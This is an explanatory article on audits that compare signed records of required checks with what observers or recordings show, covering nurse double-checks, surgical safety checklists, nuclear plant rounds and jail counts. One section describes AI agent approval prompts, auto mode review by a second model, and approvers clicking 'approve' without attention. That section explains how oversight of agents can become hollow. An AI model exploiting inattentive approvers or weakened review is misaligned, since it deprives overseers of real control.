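# Observational Audits of Whether Required Verification Checks Are Actually Performed

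## Required checks, sign-offs and what an observer can see

Many kinds of risky work include a step where someone verifies the work before it continues. For example, a second nurse confirms a dose, a pilot answers a checklist, or a person approves a command before a computer runs it. This step is a required check when a rule, procedure or law demands it. Organisations mostly know about their required checks through sign-offs, which are signatures, ticks, spoken responses or clicks that people use to state that a check took place. In an observational audit, trained people instead watch normal work, live or on a recording, and note whether the checks happen.

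In a hypothetical example, two nurses are setting up an infusion, a drug that a pump feeds slowly into a vein. The doctor has ordered 5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The patient weighs 80 kilograms, and each millilitre in the bag holds 1.6 milligrams of the drug. The first nurse multiplies 5 by 80 by 60, gets 24,000 micrograms (24 milligrams) an hour, divides by 1.6 and sets the pump to 15 millilitres an hour. She tells the second nurse the rate and asks for a signature. The second nurse sees 15 on both the first nurse's note and the pump and signs, so the chart has two signatures for a calculation that only one person did.

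Suppose the first nurse had misread the weight as 60 kilograms. The pump would run at 11.25 millilitres an hour, a quarter too slow. The second nurse would see 11.25 in both places, and the chart would have the same two signatures.

The instructions for such a check are often quite clear. *Performing an Independent Double-Check by Visual Verification*, a poster from Shared Health, the provincial health organisation of Manitoba in Canada, tells the second practitioner to do every calculation without looking at the colleague's figures, and only then to compare the results. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, explains that two people who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, whereas a checker who already knows the expected answer can repeat a colleague's error. But a second signature shares responsibility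 for the dose whether or not anyone has recalculated it, and according to ISMP, many practitioners see sharing responsibility as the main purpose of the check.

The Health and Disability Commissioner's *Opinion 21HDC01173* (2023) reports an official investigation into a real case in New Zealand in 2018, with a much worse outcome. Doctors had ordered 500 milligrams of levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, for a man in his nineties. One nurse instead took a box of levomepromazine, an antipsychotic, from the shelf where both drugs were kept under "L". The other nurse looked at the box and also saw the name they were expecting. They needed 20 ampoules to make up the dose and had to fetch more from the next ward. They then stood together and went through the ampoules, one reading out the expiry date and the other agreeing. One of them countersigned the electronic chart, which showed that both had given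 500 milligrams of levetiracetam. The man died three days later of pneumonia following the overdose. Hospital policy had required two authorised staff to check the drug and to do any calculations independently.

### The forms a check takes

In an independent double-check, a second person verifies the item without hearing what the first person found. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, the second nurse goes back to the original order, compares it with the prepared dose, and only then looks at the first nurse's verification.

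In a primed double-check, the second person verifies after the first has given information that suggests the answer. ISMP's example is a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and asks, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which investigated patient safety incidents in England, defines the category slightly more broadly. Its *Weight-based medication errors in children* also counts any check in which two people work together.

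*What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) proposes dropping the term "primed". It defines a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and a label, and a double check as the same comparison made twice. Calculating a dose is a different activity because it produces new information. A second person can calculate without knowing the first person's result, so independence makes sense there. It makes less sense for a comparison, because anyone comparing two labels has to read both, and reading the first already primes them for the second. On this view, the second nurse in the infusion scene did check the pump against the note, but nobody did the second calculation. The distinction is useful for designing procedures, but hospital research still uses "primed", and the term is practical for observers because they can often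 hear the priming happen.

Airline pilots use a challenge-and-response checklist, in which one pilot reads an item aloud (the challenge) and the other inspects the switch or display and replies. In normal operations the crew has often set the controls already, in a practised sequence. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, describe the checklist as a way to make those earlier actions more reliable. The spoken reply is therefore a sign-off, and it is useful only if the pilot has inspected the item before replying.

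### Approval prompts

The newest kind of required check concerns AI agents. Unlike a chatbot, which answers in text, an AI agent takes actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A programmer might ask an agent to repair faulty software. The agent reads the relevant files, decides on a change, and then needs to rewrite one file and run a command to test the repair. Either action could do damage if the agent has misunderstood the job, since a command can also delete a folder.

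An approval prompt is an agent's request that a person, the approver, allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the strictest arrangement is Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in this mode can read files freely but has to ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The approver sees the proposed action and can allow it once or refuse it, and on most prompts can attach a note to the agent. Anthropic explains that some prompts also include an option to stop asking about such actions, either for the rest of the session or through a saved rule. If the approver chooses that option, nobody checks the later actions it covers before the agent takes them.

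Whether a person answers any prompts depends on the settings. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place. By September 2026, sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions started in auto mode by default, while sessions on Enterprise plans still started in Manual mode. A third setting lets the agent edit files without asking, and Anthropic recommends it for code that the user is reviewing anyway. The user's review of those edits is an after-the-fact check, meaning one that someone performs or signs for after the action it should have guarded.

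A nurse can check a dose and forget to countersign, or sign an hour late. When an agent is waiting at an approval prompt, the action cannot go ahead without a click, so the sign-off is practically never missing. But the click is weak evidence that the approver checked the command, because they have to click to continue working whether or not they read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that after clicking "approve" many times, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

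### How a signed check can be hollow

Busy staff can easily sign for a check they haven't done, because signing takes a second or two and leaves a record, while the check can take minutes and usually leaves none. Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, observed staff on three children's wards in England, where two registered nurses had to "sign for" most medicines. They concluded that primed checking had developed as a practical way to meet the signature requirement. ISMP is similarly concerned about staff who treat the check as mere "cosigning".

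There are five ways in which a check can carry a proper sign-off and still be empty, or partly empty:

- Skipped. A nurse finds that the barcode scanner is holding up a dose, overrides it and signs by hand, as one described to Sutherland and colleagues.
- Partly done. Two nurses agree on the drug and the dose, but the second never confirms the rate that the first has typed into the pump.
- Done together. One nurse shows a colleague the bottle, names the drug and the volume wanted, and the colleague says yes.
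- Done after the fact. A second nurse signs for an infusion that is already running.
- Answered without looking. A pilot gives the correct reply to a checklist item while facing away from the switch.

The pump example comes from interviews with nurses in *How external and internal resources influence user action*. One oncology nurse said that two people were supposed to set the machine and confirm the rate together, and added, "We don't always do that, you're so busy". A single check can also fail in several of these ways. The New Zealand nurses worked together and did only part of the check, since one nurse later said they were paying more attention to the expiry dates than to the name of the drug.

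The people who sign for a check and the people who wrote the rule sometimes disagree about what the signature covers. Furniss, Lyons and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, describe a case at one English hospital trust. The policy intended the second signature to confirm the right patient, the right drug and the correct pump settings, but nurses thought it confirmed only what was in the bag or syringe. A nurse there could sign in good faith without looking at the pump, and a manager reading the chart would believe that somebody had checked it.

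### Three questions that audits often blur

Asking whether a check works involves three separate questions: did anybody perform it, did they follow the procedure, and would it have caught an error? There can be excellent evidence on one and none on the others. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, an article in the hospital-safety trade press, criticizes research on double-checking on these grounds. A study that measures only compliance can show whether staff did the checks, but not whether the checks reduced errors.

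An observer can most easily settle whether anybody performed the check, because most checks involve something visible or audible, such as a second person walking over, picking up the vial, reading from the chart or turning to the screen. Silent checks are harder, and an observer may well miss a nurse reading a label in passing. Still, observation is better evidence than signatures or later accounts. In the New Zealand case, one nurse stated that the pair had compared the box with the electronic chart soon after taking it from the shelf, but the other nurse did not mention this in their statement. The Health and Disability Commissioner's deputy had two signatures and both accounts but could make no finding on whether the comparison had happened, which an observer in the room would probably have known.

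To judge whether a check followed the procedure, the observer needs a specific written procedure. At the trust that Furniss and colleagues describe, two observers watching the same nurse could interpret the policy differently and disagree about whether the check was complete. With a clear rule, an observer can establish, for example, who did the arithmetic, whether one person announced the answer, which items the pair went through, and whether the signature came before or after the drug started to flow. Researchers call any observed departure from the written procedure a deviation, whether or not it was a mistake. Dismukes and Berman avoided the word "error" where they could, because some departures may have been sensible in the circumstances.

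Direct observation gives only limited evidence of attention. Berman, an airline pilot who rode in the cockpit as the observer, judged whether pilots were looking at an item by which way their heads were turned. He and Dismukes point out that pilots can face the correct panel while looking elsewhere, or look at a switch without moving their heads much. They also did not try to separate slips from deliberate shortcuts, because they usually could not infer intent with confidence. A recording of an approver's screen has the same limitation, since a file may stay open for half a minute whether or not the approver is reading it.

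Observation is least helpful for judging whether a check would have caught an error. Usually the dose is right, the switch is set or the agent's command is harmless, so a careful check and an empty one end the same way. Even a check that follows the procedure can miss an error, because the procedure may specify the wrong comparison. HSIB investigated the case of a four-year-old girl who should have received 1,500 units of a blood-thinning drug twice a day. The prescriber worked out the dose correctly but entered 15,000 units in the electronic system, and the girl received ten times the intended amount on five occasions over one weekend. A nurse who compared the syringe with that prescription, however independently, would have found that they matched. HSIB separates checking that a medicine agrees with the prescription from verifying that the prescription is appropriate. Pfeiffer and colleagues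 call the latter a plausibility review and regard it as a different kind of thinking, which draws on the checker's own knowledge and does not fit well into a routine of matching labels.

How well an independent check works also depends on what caused the mistake. ISMP expects it to work well against one person's miscalculation, because a second person will rarely make the same one. It expects less when the cause is in the surroundings, such as a badly designed label, because the label can also mislead the second person.

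A check can also depart from the procedure and still be enough to catch a particular error. The New Zealand hospital's own review found that the root cause of the death was the failure to do a proper independent double-check. The Deputy Commissioner put less weight on the type of check. She thought that neither nurse had adequately compared the drug's name with the chart, and that the mistake would have been obvious if either had read the name aloud. Two people reading a label aloud together are doing a primed check, which might have been enough here.

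To find out what a check catches, auditors therefore need errors they can count. Researchers can plant errors in the work and see whether the checker finds them. They can also compare what each patient received with what the doctor ordered, and see whether mistakes are rarer where a second person had checked.

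## Comparing the signed record with what was done

An auditor can test a sign-off when something other than the signer has also recorded the event. A camera may have filmed the room, or an electronic lock may have stored the time when a key card opened the door. These records are useful because the signer does not produce them and usually cannot change them. The auditor looks for each signed event in these records and counts how often the two agree.

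### Forty-five operations in Copenhagen

Most operating theatres use some version of the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, introduced in 2008. It has three phases: the sign-in before the anaesthetic, the time-out before the first cut and the sign-out before the patient leaves the room. Staff should say the items aloud so that the whole team hears them.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared what teams recorded with what they did in one gynaecological theatre at Rigshospitalet, a large hospital in Copenhagen. The theatre had an OR Black Box, which records video, sound and data from the surgical equipment. It captured 47 consecutive operations between August and October 2021, nearly all of them planned. The researchers excluded two, one because the sound failed and one because the patient withdrew consent.

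The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, with 15 in the sign-in, eight in the time-out and five in the sign-out. It appears only on a computer screen, where a nurse ticks the items into the patient's electronic record. Three researchers, working mostly in pairs, scored the same items from the video. They counted an item as completed if a member of staff said it aloud during the right part of the operation. The sign-in ran from the patient's arrival to the start of anaesthesia, the time-out from then until the first incision, and the sign-out from ten minutes before the surgeons began closing the wound until the patient left. Staff did not always need to use the exact wording, so a question about loose teeth counted towards the item on airway problems.

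On whether each phase took place, the two sources mostly agreed. Both showed a sign-in and a time-out in all 45 operations, while the sign-out appeared in 42 records and on 36 videos. But the average share of items completed was 89% in the records and only 47% on video. These are some of the items behind the averages, as numbers of operations out of 45:

| Checklist item | Heard on video | Ticked in the record |
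|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity (sign-in) | 45 | 39 |
| Known allergies (sign-in) | 37 | 40 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss (sign-in) | 2 | 31 |
| Blood-oxygen monitor working (sign-in) | 1 | 36 |
| Patient's identity (time-out) | 45 | 45 |
| Patient correctly positioned (time-out) | 0 | 43 |
| Team members introduced (time-out) | 3 | 43 |
| Needles, instruments and sponges counted (sign-out) | 15 | 42 |

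Nurses also appear to have ticked items in blocks. Five of the sign-in items, including blood loss and antibiotics, were ticked in the same 31 records and in none of the other 14. In those 31 records, all eight time-out items were ticked too, but no team on video completed more than six.

Because only spoken items counted, the video figure underestimates how many checks took place. Møller and colleagues report that staff did check the anaesthesia machine and the blood-oxygen monitor, but silently, so both items were scored as missing. Staff counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, though usually too early to qualify. When they mentioned the patient's position, it was generally before the anaesthetic rather than in the time-out.

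These cases explain only part of the gap. The study's item counts add up to 1,086 ticks in the records and 541 items heard on video. Counting the machine, monitor, sponge count and positioning checks as done in all 45 operations would add 163 items to the video total, less than a third of the difference. Other silent checks, such as a surgeon glancing at a scan, may account for some of the rest. But introductions have to be spoken, and the researchers heard them in three operations, although 43 records had them ticked.

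It also matters whether staff say a check aloud and when they do it. A silent check of the monitor may satisfy the person who made it, but nobody else in the room learns the result. A sponge count that ends well before the surgeons close the wound may no longer be correct when they do.

### Other operating theatres

The Copenhagen study covers a single theatre, but a Belgian team found almost the same gap with the same kind of recorder. In *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026) studied 212 operations inside blood vessels. Staff reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items on average, while reviewers saw 46.8% completed on video. The two figures were close for only one item, the patient's name. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on this study, Turley and Brindle (2026) point out that in ordinary hospital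 audits the person reporting on the checklist is also on the team performing it, and may feel pressure to report good results.

Observers in the room have also found large gaps. In *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) found 100% compliance in the patients' notes at an Australian institution, but 3.5% when they watched operations. The 3.5% measures compliance with the checklist, not the share of items completed, so it cannot be compared directly with the Danish figure.

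In Colorado, more than 90% of the hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the state's version of the checklist. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports 854 observations at ten hospitals. The observers, mostly theatre staff who were not working on the operation, watched without telling the team. Before the first incision, teams confirmed the right patient and procedure in 95–99% of cases. They introduced themselves in 30%, discussed expected blood loss in 19% and discussed how long the operation would take in 16%. At three hospitals, teams completed the checks before the anaesthetic no more than 5% of the time. The study shows that a hospital's statement that it uses a checklist is weak evidence of what happens in its theatres, but it cannot show that any particular tick was false, because it compared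 the observations with a survey and not with the sign-offs for the same operations.

Teams seem to complete the items whose purpose is obvious in every operation, such as confirming the patient's name, and skip those that seem pointless in a routine case. Biffl and colleagues offer this explanation too, suggesting that people who work together every week may see no need for introductions. Teams also often skip the last phase. *Remote assessment of real world surgical safety checklist performance* reports that teams held a time-out in 98.4% of 7,243 recorded operations at seven North American centres, and a closing debrief in 62.3%. In *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), observers saw teams attempt the sign-out in 8.8% of 294 British operations.

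Records can also understate what people did. In Copenhagen, staff confirmed the patient's identity aloud at every sign-in, but six of the records had no tick for it. At the university hospital in Graz, Austria, an earlier audit of paper forms had found that checklists were used for 93.1% of operations but only 57.2% of them were completed. The hospital's quality staff suspected that teams had made some of the checks whose boxes were blank. For *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist*, Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues (2018) sent pairs of observers to 136 operations on 36 days. The observers noted eight cases in which a team performed the sign-in without documenting it. They also saw the opposite, including two cases where the nurse ticked items although nobody had answered, and two where the nurse both asked and answered the question.

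Wrong timing was the most common fault in Graz. Observers noted 22 time-outs that began before the whole team was in the room and 14 sign-outs that took place during or after skin closure. A completed form would have looked the same as if these checks had been done at the right time.

### Door logs and cameras

Checking a door log takes much less judgement than scoring a theatre video, where observers can disagree about what they heard. On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook nuclear power station in New Hampshire checked the log of an operator assigned to walk around the plant and inspect equipment. The operator had entered "SAT", for satisfactory, against a number of areas, but the security department's key-card data indicated that nobody had entered some of them for the inspections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the case to the industry in *Information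 Notice No. 92-30* (1992), along with similar findings at the Millstone and Oyster Creek plants. Random checks at a fourth plant, Haddam Neck, had found no discrepancies.

The NRC then had its inspectors examine record-keeping at plants across the country. According to NRC's *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)* (1993), about 30 sites had at least one discrepancy between the logs and the security computer. This count shows how widespread the problem was but not how often operators made false entries, because one mismatch was enough to include a site. Plants also differed in how many doors had card readers and how many log entries they examined. At some plants, operators finished certain rounds much faster than managers expected, and where a shift required two tours, the second was often much less thorough. Door logs can help reveal these problems too.

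If the operator's card did not open the door, he almost certainly did not inspect the room, unless he followed a colleague in. Even an operator who entered may not have read the gauge. A door log would also be unlikely to expose what happened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where two technicians tested part of the system that shuts down the reactor. Their employer told the NRC that they had not followed the procedure properly and had then made up the data for the calibration sheet.

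Officers in the Special Housing Unit of the Metropolitan Correctional Center, a federal jail in Manhattan, had to count the inmates at set times and walk past the cells every 30 minutes. Two officers had to do each count and record it on a slip. On the morning of 10 August 2019, officers found Jeffrey Epstein, who was awaiting trial for sex trafficking, dead by suicide in his cell. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, DOJ OIG (2023), checked the unit's records against video. It found that staff had made no counts after 4 p.m. the previous day and no rounds after about 10:40 p.m., but had falsified the count slips and round sheets to show that they had done them.

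*Correctional Officers Charged With Falsifying Records On August 9th And 10th* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2019) summarises the indictment of two officers, which alleged that one or both had signed for five counts that nobody made. The indictment cited video showing two other officers briefly visiting the unit's common area and nobody entering the part where Epstein was held. The case ended without a trial because the officers met the conditions under which prosecutors had agreed to drop the charges. The DOJ OIG also found that other employees had produced false documents on earlier dates.

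The investigators had little video because nearly all the cameras in and around the unit had stopped recording in late July, although they still sent live pictures to the monitoring stations. In aviation, flight data recorders provide a more reliable record of what crews did, and they have shown that some skipped a required check of the controls.

### Signatures at the wrong time

A person can make a check and still sign for it at a false time. On a secure mental health ward in London, a support worker had to look through the panel in Najib Naagi's door every hour, on the half hour, to make sure he was breathing. She recorded checks at 4.30, 5.30 and 6.30 on the morning of 3 January 2025. The ward's camera showed her at the door at 4.48 and 6.18, an hour and a half apart. Naagi, who had severe lung disease, died the next day of natural causes.

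She had also looked in at 6.36, and the hospital trust's solicitor argued that this third look made the number of recorded checks correct. In *Najib Naagi*, the coroner, Hassell (2026), rejected the argument. Hourly checks are meant to limit how long a patient can be in trouble before somebody notices, and a later look cannot shorten a gap that has already passed.

Healthcare Management's *NHS Trust admits inaccurate patient records after coroner's criticism* reports that the trust's chart had the times already printed and did not let staff enter the actual time of a late check. The trust has since changed its forms to require the exact time. Staff also sometimes alter records afterwards. BBC's *Health workers falsified checks of man found dead* covers an inquest into a death at a mental health unit in Coventry, where staff had left a patient unobserved for three hours instead of checking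 every 15 minutes. A worker told the inquest of a "habit" of rewriting observation notes.

An electronic system that automatically time-stamps each signature makes false times harder to enter, but the stamp shows only when somebody signed. Suppose an infusion starts at 14:05 and the second nurse's signature is stamped 14:40. She may have checked the pump at 14:03 and signed the chart later, or she may have first seen the pump at 14:38. The signature is late in both cases, but the check itself is late only in the second. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know when the action began, when the checker was there, and when the checker signed.

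A signature made before the check is easier to interpret, because nobody can confirm something that has not happened yet. In Graz, observers once saw a nurse tick the time-out items during the sign-in. Timestamps can also show that someone ticked several items at once. The median time-out in Copenhagen lasted about 40 seconds, so eight ticks within two seconds would mean that the nurse had not ticked each item as the team said it. The Copenhagen record stored no times, so the researchers could not run this test.

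### Matching a record with a trace

The comparison itself takes four steps:

1. Choose the trace. Decide what it would contain if somebody had made the check, then confirm that it covers the whole place and period. Try it on a few checks that you have watched in person, and compare its clock with the clock behind the signatures.
2. Match the events. Pair each sign-off with the trace for the same patient, room or command, and decide beforehand how many minutes apart the two may be. Then work from the trace back to the record, since unrecorded checks will not turn up otherwise.
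3. Tabulate the agreement, with a separate count for events that appear in both sources, in only one, or in neither.
4. Interpret each kind of mismatch separately, and ask the people involved before deciding what it means.

Comparing totals is not enough. In Copenhagen, teams discussed the risk that the patient would inhale stomach contents in 30 of the 45 operations, and 31 records had a tick for it. The totals look like near-perfect agreement. But the two sources matched in only 58% of operations, and from these figures one can work out the full table:

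| | Heard on video | Not heard on video |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked in the record | 21 | 10 |
| Not ticked in the record | 9 | 5 |

In the nine operations in the lower left, the team did the check but didn't record it. A manager who treated blank boxes as skipped checks would wrongly blame those teams. In the five at the lower right, the team may have missed the item and accurately left the box blank, or done the check silently without recording it. If an event appears in both sources but at different times, the auditor should look at the gaps between checks and at whether the risky action had already begun.

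The ten cases in the upper right are the most serious and the easiest to misjudge. The check may have been silent, the camera may have missed it, or a colleague may have made it. The NRC found that some nuclear plant operators thought their signature meant only that somebody had done the round. An auditor who finds a log entry without a matching key card record should therefore look for a colleague's card record before calling the entry false. If many people have the same mismatch, the auditor should also try doing the work in the time allowed. At one plant, operators had to change in and out of protective clothing so often that they could not reasonably have finished their rounds.

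## Deciding what counts as a performed check: nurses' double-checks

Before auditors can report how often staff perform a check, they have to decide what counts as performing it. At a children's hospital in Sydney, for example, the same set of observations gives a compliance rate of 93.5% if primed double-checks count and 1% if they don't.

### Two headlines from one study

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for most medicines, and a flow chart set out what each of the two nurses should do.

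The seven observers had nursing or pharmacy qualifications and trained for eight weeks. They recorded what each nurse prepared and gave, and how any second nurse checked it, but they had no access to the patients' charts. A separate reviewer later compared their notes with the charts to find errors. The reviewer did not know which doses a second nurse had checked, so this could not make the reviewer more lenient.

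Observers put each dose into one of four categories:

- Independent: the nurses completed every step that the observer could see, and neither gave the other any information about what to expect.
- Primed: one nurse gave the other such information on at least one step.
- Incomplete: the nurses left out at least one step.
- None: no second nurse checked the dose.

The steps included comparing the medicine with the chart and checking the amount in the syringe and the final preparation. Westbrook and colleagues left out the patient identity check, although the policy required it.

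Policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Of these, 36 (1.0%) got an independent check, 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed one, and 231 (6.5%) got an incomplete one or none. Two nurses therefore completed a check for 3,332 doses (93.5%), but they did it as the policy required for 1%. A report that gives only one of these rates will mislead readers who want to know the other.

The 1% comes from a strict rule that treated any amount of priming the same. If a nurse mentioned the drug's name once and a colleague then checked everything else separately, the check went into the same category as one in which a nurse held up a syringe and asked for a quick yes. Westbrook and colleagues could not tell from their data whether the amount of priming made a difference, so the other 99% may include many checks in which the second nurse did useful work.

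### Errors with and without a second nurse

The reviewer counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for wrong timing. This broad definition helps to explain why the error rates are so high:

| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a completed double-check | 3,332 | 416 |
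| Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an error with and without a double-check, after adjusting for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances. A value of 1 means the odds are the same. When policy required a double-check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double-checking and errors or their potential severity. Errors were less common and potentially less serious when nurses chose to double-check.

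These results cannot show whether independent checks work. The study included only 43 of them, so the researchers combined them with the primed checks. The analysis therefore in effect compares two nurses working together with one nurse working alone. In the group where policy required the check, the comparison is also imprecise because only 231 doses had no completed check. The confidence interval includes both a fall of about a third in the odds of an error and a rise of about a fifth.

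The voluntary checks are hard to interpret. Only seven of the 416 were independent, so if the voluntary checks did prevent errors, nearly all of them did so despite the priming. Priming therefore may not explain why the required checks failed. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that nurses ask for a second opinion when they are unsure, and that a check is more likely to help then. Nurses with less than two years' experience were indeed more likely to ask. But careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes anyway, and adjusting for experience or workload would not fully remove that effect. Chance could also explain the difference between the two odds ratios, which are close. Simulation trials, in which researchers plant errors and assign nurses to check in different ways, can test the effect of checking more directly.

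Each double-check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for her. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the hospital used about 133 nurse-hours a day on required double-checks, at a cost of roughly A$2.7 million a year. Some hospitals have made routine double-checks optional.

### The 30% from Derby

The American government's patient-safety website PSNet summarises *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration* (Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy, 2014) as finding that nurses independently double-checked only 30% of doses. That still appears to be far more than the 1% from Sydney.

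The full account in Alsulami's doctoral thesis, *Medication errors in children* (2013), shows that the 30% refers to a single step, calculating the dose. Alsulami watched nurses give 2,000 doses at Derbyshire Children's Hospital in England in 2012 and scored up to 15 steps for each dose. For most steps, the hospital required both nurses to check the item but let them do so together. For the calculation, each nurse was supposed to work out the dose separately and then compare answers. Alsulami saw this happen for 591 doses, or 30%. Rates for the other steps ranged from 67% for labelling the syringes used to flush a drip to 99% for measuring the dose.

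The thesis has no figure comparable to the 1% from Sydney. If a check counted only when the nurses had completed every step, the rate in Derby would be at most 30% and could be much lower. If the nurses also could not give each other any information on any step, the rate might fall close to the Sydney figure. Alsulami did not record what the nurses told each other, so nobody can calculate that rate.

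The 30% may also understate how often nurses calculated doses separately. Alsulami wrote that independent calculation was "often not obviously performed", and an observer can easily miss a nurse doing a simple sum in her head. The percentage is also based on all 2,000 doses. Some of them may not have needed any arithmetic, so the figure depends on whether the observer scored those as done or missed.

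The two studies' error rates also depend on definitions. Alsulami counted 191 errors, or 9.6 per 100 doses, compared with about 72 per 100 doses that needed a double-check in Sydney. In 64 of the 191, a parent gave the medicine without a nurse watching. This broke hospital policy, but the child may well have received the right dose. Without these cases, the rate falls to 6.4 per 100. The difference from Sydney is far too large to attribute to the nurses alone, since a separate reviewer there compared every dose with the chart and the manufacturer's instructions.

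### Injectable drugs in Dutch hospitals

Dutch researchers have twice audited how nurses give intravenous drugs to adults. The first audit, *Protocol compliance of administering parenteral medication in Dutch hospitals* (Schilp, Boot and colleagues, 2014), covered 2,154 observations at 19 hospitals in 2011 and 2012. The observation form had nine steps, including a check by a second nurse. Nurses completed all nine in 19% of observations. They did the second-nurse check in 52%, less often than any other step. Schilp and colleagues thought 52% was probably an overestimate, because observers had found it difficult to tell whether the check had taken place.

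The second audit had more explicit rules. *Tweede evaluatie van het VMS Veiligheidsprogramma* (Klopotowska, Schutijser and colleagues, 2016), a report on the Dutch hospital safety programme, counted the second check as done only if the second nurse came to the patient's room and confirmed the drug, the patient, the route into the body and the rate. If a nurse scanned barcodes to confirm the drug and the patient, those two parts counted as done without a colleague. By these rules, nurses completed the second check in 48% of 349 observations at 15 hospitals. For the individual parts, the figures were 95% for the drug, 71% for the patient, 63% for the route and 49% for the rate.

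The Dutch observers did not score independence. Their 48% therefore resembles the 93.5% from Sydney more than the 1%, because primed checks could count towards it. It is still about half as high. Here are the main results side by side:

| Place | What counted as a performed check | Share of doses |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Two nurses completed every visible step, with no priming | 1% |
| Sydney | Two nurses completed every visible step, with or without priming | 93.5% |
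| Derby | Both nurses checked that it was the correct drug | 98% |
| Derby | Each nurse calculated the dose separately | 30% |
| Netherlands | A second nurse or a barcode scan confirmed the drug | 95% |
| Netherlands | The second check covered the drug, patient, route and rate | 48% |

Definitions explain much of this spread. All three places score above 90% when the only question is whether a second check covered the drug. The Dutch figure falls to 48% mainly because it also requires checks of the route and the rate, which Westbrook and colleagues do not list among the steps their observers scored. Under the Sydney study's definition, a double-check could count as complete even if nobody had confirmed the pump setting.

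Different definitions don't explain all the variation between hospitals. All the Dutch hospitals in the second audit used the same form, yet nurses completed the whole protocol in 32% to 77% of observations at the four best hospitals and in 0% to 9% at the four worst. Some of this variation may come from the observers, since a single researcher usually covered each hospital. The three places also had different patients and drugs. In Derby, four in five doses were oral, while the Dutch researchers watched only intravenous doses. We therefore cannot tell from these audits whether nurses in one country check more thoroughly than nurses in another.

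### Why nurses skip or share checks

The 2026 review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* covers 14 studies and finds that the most common obstacles to double-checking are unavailable colleagues, heavy workloads, and interruptions. In one survey of 48 British children's nurses, 41 said interruptions made double-checking harder, 40 blamed staff shortages and workload, and 31 said a second nurse was often not available. Crowded medication rooms are another obstacle because nurses have little space or quiet to work separately.

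Nurses also used their judgement in deciding whether to ask for a check. They told researchers that they were less likely to ask if they knew the patient or had given the drug often, and more likely to ask if the drug seemed dangerous or the calculation was difficult. Junior nurses sometimes avoided asking senior ones because they worried about annoying them or appearing to question their expertise. On some wards, leaving out checks had become normal.

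Training can fail to increase double-checking when second checkers are hard to find. The review describes a neonatal intensive care unit in Malaysia where researchers secretly observed nurses before and after a programme of lectures, posters and new written procedures. The share of doses for which a second nurse checked the calculation fell from 79% to 5%. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to nurses' difficulty finding a free colleague and their reluctance to interrupt a busy one.

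Observation supports some of these explanations. Schilp and colleagues found that nurses completed an average of 6.9 of the nine steps when someone disturbed them and 7.4 when nobody did, a real but small difference. In Derby, nurses calculated doses separately almost twice as often at weekends (48%) as on weekdays (25%), and Alsulami suggests that they had fewer interruptions then. Yet both nurses were less likely to be at the bedside at weekends (68%, against 87% on weekdays). Almost all the nurses in the British survey said weekends made no difference. They may have been thinking of the double-check as a whole, but their answers are still a reason not to rely on surveys alone.

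Nurses may also share a check because they believe the rule requires it. When Alsulami and colleagues asked children's nurses to define double-checking, only one of the 35 who answered gave a definition that matched hospital policy. More than half of the survey's respondents said they had received no formal training in it. *Medication double-checking procedures in clinical practice* (Schwappach, Pfeiffer and Taxis, 2016) reports that most guidelines do not explain in detail what a double-check is or how to do one. In practice, the term can even mean one person doing the same check twice.

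The Sydney policy was detailed, yet nurses there almost never checked independently, so vague guidance cannot be the whole explanation. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that some nurses may not have read or fully understood the policy. They also question whether nurses on a busy ward can do independent checks on such a scale.

### Writing a coding scheme

A coding scheme is the set of written rules observers use to categorise what they see. Auditors should settle it before collecting data, since it is easy to favour a convenient definition once the results are in.

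1. List the observable components. Start with the written procedure and turn each requirement into something that an observer can see or hear. "Verify the rate", for example, might become "the second nurse looks at the order and then at the pump display". Allow four answers for each component: done, not done, not applicable and could not see. Otherwise a tablet that needs no arithmetic, or a nurse who calculates silently, may look like a missed check. If the hospital uses barcode scanners, decide which components a scan can replace.

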